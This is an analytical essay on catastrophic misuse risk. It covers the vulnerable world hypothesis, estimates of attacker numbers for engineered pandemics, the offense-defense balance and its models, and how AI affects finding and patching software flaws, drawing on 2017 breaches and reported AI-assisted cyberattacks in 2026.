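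The two results show how much the estimated danger depends on who counts as a holder. They are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the weapon exists and never fails, and being able to edit genes is very far from being able to end civilization. Sotos says that the number of people who actually engineer organisms is certainly far smaller than his count.

The independence assumption also affects the estimate. Attempts can all fail for the same reason, such as a weapon design that doesn't work. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, the chance of at least one success can't exceed 80 percent, however many people have the weapon. On the other hand, attacks can encourage more attacks. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by a private person, the idea would occur to everyone with a similar grievance, so f would rise.

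The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. If ten companies have similar AI models and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. The company that publishes will probably be the one that most underrates the danger. Bostrom and his coauthors call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Power can also be spread in a way that reduces the risk. Suppose one leader in a thousand would fire a catastrophic weapon without good reason. If five leaders share control and three have to agree, the chance of this falls to about one in 100 million, provided they judge independently and can't talk each other into it. If each of the five instead has his own weapon and can fire it alone, the chance rises to about one in 200, even though power is still spread equally among five people.

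### Who the holders are

The number of people who hold a dangerous capability can be a misleading measure of the danger. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two worlds. In one, many kinds of weapons could destroy the world, and nearly everyone has access to them. In the other, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The second world could easily be more dangerous, even though it looks safer, if the people with access there are much more violent.

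This estimate can be used to judge how much screening would help. If ten thousand laboratory workers hold a capability and a background check removes nine in ten of the malicious ones, the chance of an attack in the example above falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Bostrom thinks screening could help in the first years of a dangerous technology, while it still takes special equipment and training. The same check applied to a billion people would leave about a hundred attackers, and if the capability comes from a model with open weights, nobody is in a position to run the check.

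Lack of skill can prevent more attacks than screening. Suppose that a billion people have a capability but only one in ten thousand knows how to use it for mass harm. If malice is as common among these 100,000 people as among everyone else, the expected number of attacks falls from 1,000 to 0.1. If malice is ten times rarer among them, the chance of at least one attack is 1 percent, the same as with ten thousand skilled holders who have the average rate of malice. Much of our present safety may come from this lack of skill. An AI model could remove that protection by giving malicious people the skill they lack.

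Selection can also make the average holder more dangerous, because people who go looking for a weapon are more malicious than average. Suppose that a thousand of a billion holders are malicious, and that a new restriction deters everyone except the million most determined. The number of holders has fallen by 99.9 percent, but if the malicious thousand are among those who remain, the expected number of attacks is unchanged. In the extreme case, which Sotos mentions, a person acquires the skill specifically to end civilization, and one such person is enough regardless of how malicious the average holder is.

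*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti (2025) of the research organization GovAI, is the most careful attempt to put real numbers into such a formula. Righetti estimates the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer one without help from AI. Each year, by his estimates, 0.3 per million biologists with a laboratory doctorate would try, compared with 0.03 per million people with a science or engineering degree and 0.01 per million others. About one attack in five would cause an epidemic. Together, these estimates give a 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic each year.

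Righetti then supposes that AI systems enable an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also help attackers plan. The number of able people rises elevenfold, to about 981,000, but the yearly chance rises only about sevenfold, to 1 percent, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that are less likely to try. The risk would rise even less without Righetti's further assumption that AI help doubles the rate of trying in those groups. This assumption seems sensible, since people are more likely to attempt what they think they can do, but it means that f can't be treated as a constant.

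His 90 percent range for the scenario with AI is wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent a year. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates, and their median was 0.6 percent.

These attempt rates are 3 to 100 times lower than the table's one in a million. The difference would matter greatly for a group of 100,000 holders but very little for a billion, because even the lowest rate would then produce ten attempts a year. The harm is also far smaller than in Bostrom's hypothesis. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, roughly one five-hundredth of the devastation threshold. He expects an average of 2,000 deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 with it. That is a serious reason to restrict a capability, whether or not the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

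### Why halving the residual may not help much

An alternative to restricting technology is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy things. Bostrom is pessimistic about this. He suggests that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

We don't know how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. If a technology lets each attacker kill a billion people, two are enough. If it lets each kill a million, it takes about 1,200. Bostrom proposes that, if a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the number each person could kill is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers required is then about equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude.

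His figures can be reconstructed by assuming that the residual is one in a million of the world's population, or 8,000 people, and that all of them would attack. If the world is vulnerable, the number of attackers required is between 1 and 8,000. Halving the residual to 4,000 saves civilization only if the number required is more than 4,000. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 8,000 spans 3.9 orders of magnitude, and the part above 4,000 spans only 0.3, so halving removes 0.3/3.9 of the risk, or about 8 percent. The reduction would be 10 percent with a residual of a thousand people and 5 percent with a million.

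This assumes the probability is spread evenly, which is a guess. If technologies that only just reach the threshold are more common than ones that exceed it a thousandfold, halving the residual would help more. The argument also applies only to all-or-nothing devastation. For lesser harms, halving the number of attackers would roughly halve the deaths, saving about 7,000 lives a year under Righetti's estimates for the scenario with AI.

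Halving the number of holders would lower the expected number of malicious holders only as much as halving the share of people who are malicious. But the number of holders can be cut by much more than half. If only 10,000 people ever have a technology, the expected number of malicious holders falls from 8,000 to 0.01, and no campaign against hatred or despair could achieve a comparable reduction. This favors restriction wherever it is possible, but it is no longer possible once anyone can download the capability.

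### How many people want mass harm

Few groups have seriously tried to kill on this scale. Bostrom names Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would likely have used them. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its subway attack killed fewer than twenty people. This suggests that s was low even for a well-equipped group. It is weaker evidence about f, because many people who would use an easy weapon never try to build a difficult one.

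*What is malevolence?* cites a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 percent agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. That is more than 160,000 per million people, whereas Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million biologists would try to make a virus in a given year. Most of those who agreed will never seriously hurt anyone, and "some people" may mean someone like a former boss. The study therefore can't provide a value for f, but it is evidence against the idea that malice itself is extremely rare.

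People who kill strangers usually lack the skills that a more difficult weapon would require. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average US mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-30s without particular expertise or resources, and raises the question of whether he would use a bioweapon instead of bullets if he could. Nobody knows the answer, but a shooter who wants to kill particular people, or to be seen doing it, may have no use for a disease.

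The term "apocalyptic residual" also covers people with different motives. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these goals. A group that wants to provoke a war it expects to win would be foolish to release a pathogen that kills its own members. The fraction f therefore differs by weapon and is probably smaller for weapons that can't be aimed.

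The share of holders who would misuse a capability is much larger for lesser harms. Bostrom notes that anonymous hackers have disabled city services to extort money, and that others attack out of ideology or curiosity. He thinks far fewer people would use nuclear weapons, though for similar reasons. Someone will therefore misuse a model that finds software flaws, and the important question is how much damage each attack does before defenders can respond.

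AI developers have made it more urgent to estimate the other terms of the formula. Righetti quotes a 2025 warning from OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The warning is about how many people could succeed, not how many would try. Developers could get some idea of how many would try from the requests they log, though many of those asking for such help will be students, novelists or people testing the safeguards.

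### Doubts about the premises

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post with nearly the same title as Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking, though people claim one for each. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. By Sandberg's measure, nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons take large support teams.

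This is good evidence that danger is not already rising steadily. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, since easy nukes would have broken suddenly with every earlier trend. Lethality per dollar also matters less to a thief than to a builder, and someone who steals an AI model can copy it for almost nothing.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. For each unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent, one can imagine another that it would cause, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He is right that Bostrom's paper mainly considers one side of this. Bostrom admits this, and says he is offering one consideration and leaving the overall verdict open.

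Another reason for doubt is that terrible things that look feasible have not happened. Either they are harder than they look, or the people who want them are less competent than we fear, or existing precautions work better than we think. Any of these would make N × f × s smaller. But many of the relevant technologies are only a few decades old, and a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year would usually not have happened in that time.

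The urn may be a poor model because its inventions arrive at random and each has a fixed color, when in fact one invention can make another less dangerous. A virus that is a black ball in a world without vaccines may be a gray one in a world where vaccines are cheap and fast. But a remedy has to be in use everywhere, not just invented, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Some optimists overlook this when they conclude that the safest course is to invent everything as quickly as possible so that the remedies arrive sooner.

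In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes the idea that technologies are drawn from the urn at random. He argues that researchers could map possible technologies in advance, including how each depends on others, and so find the black balls before anyone draws them. A good mechanic has a rough map of this kind for a car and knows which parts do what and which tend to fail, even when the owner has no idea why it broke down. Engineers build technologies in steps that they can explain, so Ćirković thinks that such a map must be possible and that skeptics bear the burden of proving otherwise.

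They could reply that nuclear fission was hard to map before physicists understood the nucleus. A public map would also recreate Szilard's problem by showing the apocalyptic residual where to look for the most dangerous inventions. Partial maps would still be useful. Bostrom himself allows that some dangerous technologies show signs of danger in advance, and he advises against work on cheaper methods of enriching uranium for that reason.

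Ćirković also argues that the size of the residual is not fixed. He suggests that totalitarianism creates many of its members, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a state that watches everyone to stop the residual may enlarge it. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković calls for research on the effect. But the possibility is a reason to doubt any calculation that changes N and assumes f stays the same.

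Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He thinks most technology enthusiasts take this for granted without having argued for it. He used to believe it himself but now doubts it. He sees many possible positions on a continuum between the two hypotheses.

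One argument for a friendly world is that if a simple recipe for ruin existed, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen replies that chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, while people who understand a subject can search it on purpose. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would think the idea of a burning planet absurd until their chemists learned that burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. (He has not done the detailed calculations.)

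No ordinary test can decide between the hypotheses, because they concern all the technologies people might ever invent, which are far too many to explore. Nielsen thinks knowledge of past surprises, such as fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, can still make one hypothesis more plausible than the other.

He also corrects his early mistake of thinking that physics and the current level of technology settle whether a recipe for ruin exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, fire-retardant materials and building codes. A pathogen that would start a pandemic in one population may not spread in another whose immune systems already produce the right antibodies.

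## Working out whether a technology favors attack or defense

Fire engines protect a city only if putting out a fire isn't much harder than starting one. Scholars of international security call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance. They define it in several ways, and each definition requires different information to assess.

### What an assessor has to find out

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the balance between attack and defense in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, a state that arms itself to feel safer makes its neighbors less safe. The dilemma is mild when defense has the advantage, because a state can then protect itself without being able to conquer anyone. To judge which has the advantage, Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each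 dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. He also asked whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

To answer the question about cost, an assessor needs to know the price of an additional attack and the price of stopping it. The question about timing depends on what a surprise attack would destroy and what the victim could still do afterwards. The two answers can conflict. In the Cold War, attack was easier than defense, but striking first gained little as long as the other side's submarines survived.

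Jervis compared the fortifications of some periods to the pistol in the American West, because both made the weak more equal to the strong. The comparison is misleading if we care about people's freedom, because a fortress stops an attack, while a pistol in Schmidt's Wild West only lets its owner shoot first.

The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) treated timing separately and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 million and the cheapest army that could win costs $3 million, the balance is 3 to 1, which favors defense. If a $100 attack gets past anything less than $10,000 of defense, the balance is about 1 to 100.

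To use this ratio, an assessor has to decide what counts as a successful attack and then find the way to achieve it with the least investment. That is hard because nobody may have thought of that way yet. The assessor also has to choose how to measure investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that each side's investment can be measured in money, in military capability or in what the investor gives up. The choice matters because a suicide bomber and a mercenary may spend the same amount on explosives, but only the mercenary counts his own death as a loss.

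Whether an attack is worthwhile to someone depends on its value to them as well as its cost. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, therefore compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defense to the defender, minus its cost. She makes this comparison for particular opponents and argues that sweeping claims about all of cyberspace are misguided.

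Slayton also argues that the costs depend heavily on skill. An organization that checks software for common errors, keeps scanning for flaws and installs updates gets more protection for its money than one that doesn't. Attackers need more skill as their goals become more complex. Stealing files is fairly easy, but sabotaging a machine is much harder because the attacker has to understand the machine as well as the computer that controls it.

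*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) uses as its main example Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. The paper estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, mainly because they needed expensive intelligence about the equipment, and that it delayed the program by less than three months. But both sides valued the program at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker might still have thought the operation worth its cost. An earlier cost model had put Iran's costs at seven times the attackers'. Analysts disagree about which side paid more even for one of the best-known cyberattacks, and they will find it harder to compare the costs of attacks that haven't happened yet.

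An assessor who follows Slayton has to know what attackers want and how competent defenders are. Motives are hardest to account for with the apocalyptic residual, whose members may value success above anything they would lose by it. Only their means limit them, so the simple cost ratio is more useful for assessing them.

Differences in competence make it hard to give one answer for a whole technology. The same AI model might favor defense when a criminal attacks a bank that has a large security team, but favor attack when he targets a small clinic. Nobody can assess every pairing of attacker and defender, so it would be more practical to look at typical defenders first, and then at the weakest ones whose failure would hurt many other people.

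### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Another problem is that a fixed cost ratio implies $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million whenever $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this is often false, because the balance can change as both sides spend more.

They start with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They derive two measures from it:

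- Ratio-for-success is D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. It shows how much poorer than the defender an attacker can be and still succeed.
- Success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio of the two investments, for example at one to one, and gives the attacker's expected success.

Both measures are useful for deciding whether to spread a capability. Ratio-for-success helps estimate how many people would have the resources for an attack, and so how many holders to count as dangerous. Success-from-a-ratio, measured at equal investment, better approximates what would happen if everybody had the same tool.

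Garfinkel and Dafoe apply these measures to an army trying to cross a border at any of ten points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. To break through at a point, the attacker must outnumber the defender there by more than two to one, and each side can fit at most one unit of troops at any point.

Suppose a defender spreads its forces evenly across ten points, an attacker can send at most one unit to each point, and each defending unit destroys two attacking units before it is destroyed. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, loses 0.2 units destroying the 0.1 units there, and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. The total is still 1.2 with three units each, but falls to 0.8 with four. With five, nothing gets through, because the half unit at each point can destroy the one unit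 that the attacker can send there.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of investment, the attacker can concentrate on gaps that the defender can't afford to close, but at high levels the defender covers every point. In 1940, Germany exploited such a gap when it invaded France around the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that covered only part of France's eastern border. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended the line, so the defense might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

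This pattern will appear if four conditions hold. First, defense wins at any point where it is at full strength. Second, the defender can reach full strength at every point. Third, at some lower level of defensive investment, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds if and only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition that defenders can reach full strength everywhere. A ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. In a standard model, if an attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it.

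Suppose P is one half and every missile that gets past the interceptors hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce five hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. To keep hits at five against a hundred missiles, the defender would need more than 400 interceptors. Growth on both sides therefore favors the attacker at every level. The result is less clear for drone swarms, because defending drones may be able to hover, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers each.

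Much of AI's effect on conflict may come from increasing quantities that already matter, such as the number of drones a military can deploy or the number of software flaws a searcher can find. If so, giving both sides better AI is like giving both a larger budget, which can favor either the attacker or the defender.

### Ten flaws in one program

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are exploitable flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. In their model, an attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws he finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that defenders have missed.

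Suppose that a program has ten flaws and an attacker wants, on average, one zero day, meaning a flaw the defender hasn't found. If the defender finds one flaw, the attacker has to find about 1.1. If the defender finds five, the attacker has to find two, which takes 40 percent of the defender's effort. If the defender finds nine, the attacker has to find all ten. The attacker therefore needs the least effort relative to the defender when the defender finds half the flaws.

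A simpler version gives the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw independently with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw found. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of this is p(1 − p) for a single flaw, so with ten flaws the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance of a successful attack |
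|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

Suppose a tool raises p, the share of flaws that each side finds. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 makes a successful attack almost certain, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 makes one unlikely. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the danger unchanged, although each side finds nine times as many flaws. Better tools can therefore help either attackers or defenders, depending on where p starts and ends. Progress may also be gradual, and attackers can do a lot of damage while p is near 0.5.

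The good result at 0.99 assumes, among other things, that the number of flaws is small and fixed. With a hundred flaws instead of ten, the chance of a successful attack at 0.99 is 63 percent, and with a thousand it is practically 100 percent. Developers also keep adding flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that real systems are rarely static and that even repairs can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to benefit decisively only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

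The example also assumes that everyone installs each fix at once. When both sides can find 99 percent of flaws, a fully updated computer has a 9 percent chance of being open to attack. If it is missing one in ten of the available fixes, that chance rises to 68 percent, which is slightly worse than when both sides could find only one flaw in ten. People who are slow to update therefore get little benefit from the defender's better search.

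The assumption that both sides search equally well matters even more. If the defender finds 90 percent of flaws and the attacker finds 10 percent, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding. If the figures are reversed, he is practically certain to succeed. This is the basic argument for giving a new tool to defenders first, as Anthropic did.

Assuming independence, by contrast, makes the example too pessimistic in some cases. If both sides use similar tools, they may often find the same flaws. Suppose that each finds half of the flaws, but the defender finds 80 percent of those the attacker finds. The attacker's chance then falls from 94 to 65 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human searchers do, and they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for this reason. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005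 that human searchers overlap so little that repairing flaws barely hinders attackers.

An attack may need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, for example, used four zero-day flaws in Windows. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each have an independent 50 percent chance of finding any given one. The attacker has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, but only a 22 percent chance of finding at least four.

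### Whether anyone can know the balance in advance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology changes the balance much. He notes that the share of people who die in war has shown almost no long-run trend since 1400, although weapons have changed enormously. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving either hackers or their victims a decisive advantage. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and he sees no noticeable change in biological attacks. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security too.

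Defenders also adapt, so shifts in the balance are partly self-correcting. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* takes the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any defense that costs less than the carriers are worth, and the more it stands to lose, the more kinds of defense are worth buying. But this requires that such a defense exists and that the navy has time to buy it before the drones arrive. It also requires money, and a town may be unable to afford a defense even if it would be worth the price.

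Other skeptics doubt that we can measure the balance at all. A Cato Institute commentary on cyber security says the literature became confused about how to measure it and even about its central variables. More than forty years after Jervis, Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asked whether there is a meaningful balance that substantially affects the likelihood and severity of war.

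The First World War is evidence both for and against the skeptics. On the conventional account, machine guns and barbed wire moved the balance sharply toward defense, so technology can change it a great deal. But the European powers didn't recognize the change until they were stuck in trench warfare. If general staffs that had studied war for decades could be so wrong about weapons they already owned, we should be modest about forecasting the effects of an AI model that nobody has used yet.

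Given this uncertainty, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines only which changes would shift the balance toward attack or defense, not where it stands now. That is often enough to decide which defenses to fund, but not whether to release a capability for mass harm, because the balance can shift toward defense and still leave attackers far ahead.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* gives several reasons not to be reassured by Tabarrok's evidence, one of which is that war deaths don't measure the balance. Theorists expect more wars when attack is easy but longer wars when defense is easy, and long wars can kill more people. Territory might be a better measure, and it suggests a very different history. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four largest political units of 100,000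 years ago almost certainly controlled less than 1 percent.

Even a brief advantage for attackers can do permanent harm. Stronger neighbors have destroyed or permanently conquered many societies, and a later return to the normal balance would not have undone those losses. Tabarrok's explanation for stability is also weakest for the attackers who matter most here, because someone in the apocalyptic residual may have nothing he wants to defend.

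The worst wars have become deadlier even though the average shows no trend. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several have every century since. Another explanation, from a commenter on the reply to Tabarrok, is that wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed a larger share of the country's people than many modern wars, but it hardly affected the world total. Even the Second World War killed only about 3 percent of humanity, so this trend doesn't show that a much larger catastrophe is likely.

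The main problem with averages is that they are a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill 15 percent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. There is a 55 percent chance that six centuries of records would contain no such event, and the death rate would then look stable throughout. Yet with today's population, the expected toll would be 1.2 million deaths a year.

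Tabarrok's evidence is still a good reason to doubt predictions that a new technology will make ordinary crime or war several times worse, since many such predictions would have been wrong. But it does little to justify publishing something that could kill millions of people if the prediction were right just once.

### Signs to look for

An assessor who can't calculate the balance between attack and defense can still look for signs of which side a technology favors, although these signs can't be added up into a score. For mass harm, response time and whether the damage spreads on its own probably matter most, because they determine whether defenders get a chance to learn from the first attack.

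- How much does a successful attack cost, compared with the defense that would stop it? The price of an attempt can mislead. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a British government estimate of about £65 for a full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network, but no public model completed it. If one attempt in ten succeeded, a success would cost £650. The cost of defense should include everyone who has to pay for it.
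- How long do defenders have to respond? The relevant comparison is between the time from the first warning to serious harm and the time it takes to develop a remedy and get it to the people who need it. If a remedy takes six months and the harm takes a week, people can't rely on abortive control, however good the remedy is.
- Does defense have to cover every target? If 99 percent of 10,000 buildings have good locks, a burglar can still enter a hundred of them, but the other 9,900 are safe. If all the buildings share a tunnel, one bad lock can expose them all, and protecting 99 percent may achieve very little.
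- Can anyone identify the attackers? It helps to know how often investigators have traced similar attacks, how long it took and whether they could prove it in court. Where the answers are poor, defenders can't count on deterrence and have to block attacks instead.
- Does the damage spread by itself? If each victim passes the harm on to two others, one case can become more than a million after twenty rounds, so the cost of the first attack says almost nothing about the harm. An assessor should then find out what share of people would need protection before the spread stops, and whether defenders could reach that share in time.

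## Judging the balance in computer security

Defenders' prospects look better in software than in any other field. A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and one fix can serve all its customers. AI makes this search easier. This is the best argument that AI will help defenders more than attackers, but it applies to companies that make software, and most of the organizations that attackers break into only use it.

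### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Repairing a flaw in widely used software usually takes four steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw and tells the software's maintainers privately.
2. The maintainers confirm it, write a fix and test that the fix doesn't break anything else.
3. They publish the fix, with a short notice of what was wrong and which versions have the flaw.
4. Every organization that uses the software works out whether it has one of those versions, tests the update on its own systems and installs it.

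Until the maintainers publish the fix, the flaw is dangerous only if an attacker has found it independently or somebody leaks it. Publishing the fix protects everyone who installs it, but attackers also learn from it that the flaw exists and roughly where it is, so people who haven't installed the fix are in more danger than before.

Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack. An organization that installs fixes after 14 days is never exposed to that attack, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the first organization is exposed for 13 days and the second for 59. Finding and repairing flaws faster doesn't shorten the period of exposure, because it comes after the fix is released.

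Maintainers already fix flaws fairly quickly. Murphy and Stone cite Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Of the previously unknown flaws the team reported, maintainers fixed 96.9 percent, by its count, before its deadline for making them public, normally 90 days. Many attacks succeed long after a fix is available, against organizations that haven't installed it.

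Some organizations can't install a security fix even if they want to. In 2014, researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet relied on. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could update quickly. But makers of industrial control systems and network equipment had built the same code into their products, and their customers had to wait weeks for each maker to rebuild and test its own update. Customers whose maker had gone out of business never got one.

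### Organizations that update slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate about whether AI favors attack or defense assumes a defender who responds to danger by spending more. This is true of Google, but they think it is false of most companies. They use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a 2025 British government survey that they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. (The first figure may make businesses look worse than they are, since a small shop whose computers update themselves has no need of a policy.)

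Their two main cases come from 2017. The WannaCry attack spread by itself between Windows computers that lacked a fix Microsoft had published two months earlier. It reached hundreds of thousands of machines and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for years and told Microsoft only after hackers leaked the agency's method of exploiting it.

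Equifax, a US credit reporting company, tried to install a critical fix and finished most of the work within days, but it missed one old web application that wasn't on any list. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to make a complete inventory of its systems and automate its updates.

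If so many organizations are this careless, it is surprising that attackers haven't robbed more of them. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of attackers. Breaking into a company used to take hours of skilled work, few people had the skill, and those who did had some reason to fear prison, so a poorly defended company could expect attackers to leave it alone. AI weakens this protection by doing much of the work, coaching people who lack the skill, and removing habits and traces that investigators use to identify an attacker. One of the authors tested part of the argument. Using an AI model from 2024 and public information about several serious known flaws, he produced working attacks within hours.

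A company could still rationally do nothing if a break-in would cost it less than good security. Murphy and Stone reply that a company that waits may find no one to hire once many others have been attacked too, and that replacing old systems takes years. They also point out that much of the harm falls on other people. When attackers steal a company's customer records, the customers have to deal with the identity theft, though they had no say in how the company protected itself.

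They recommend that each organization give one executive the authority to order security changes, keep a complete list of its systems, and measure how long it takes to install fixes everywhere. They also recommend that organizations check their suppliers' security records and use AI to review their own code. They want governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, to subsidize security audits for small firms, and to fund defensive tools that take little effort to use. Most of this is ordinary good management, and Equifax's auditors had already recommended some of it. The right to sue is more promising for large companies because it makes them pay for harm they can now ignore. A small clinic may never hear of the law, so subsidies or automatic updates would probably help it more.

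The slow updaters are also a problem for the idea that spreading a capability gives people reciprocal power. A clinic with no security staff gains little from being allowed to download the best flaw-finding model, while a criminal who wants to attack the clinic gains a lot.

### How well AI finds and repairs flaws

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organizers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. By DARPA's count, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

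These were good results for the time, and AI models have become much better since. But the systems found more flaws than they repaired, so an attacker with a system that found the same 54 flaws would have had 11 left to use. The contest also covered only the first two steps of the chain, so it didn't measure how quickly a hospital or a town council would install the repairs.

By autumn 2026, maintainers were repairing far more real flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes figures from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month, and large technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update. Horne said that AI was helping people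 find and fix flaws faster than ever.

We can't tell from a thousand repairs what share of Linux's serious flaws is left, and that share made a large difference in the ten-flaw example. If Linux had 1,100 serious flaws, its maintainers have nearly finished, but if it had 20,000, they have barely started and attackers with similar tools still have many to exploit.

As of November 3, according to Martin's account of the officials' warnings, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Within three weeks, the NCSC was reporting a clear rise in attacks, though mostly of a kind that fixing software does little to prevent.

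### What happened in autumn 2026

On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used programs, built for authorized testing, that let an AI agent test a network's security on its own. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the attacks' low cost mainly on the wide availability of these programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network for later use.

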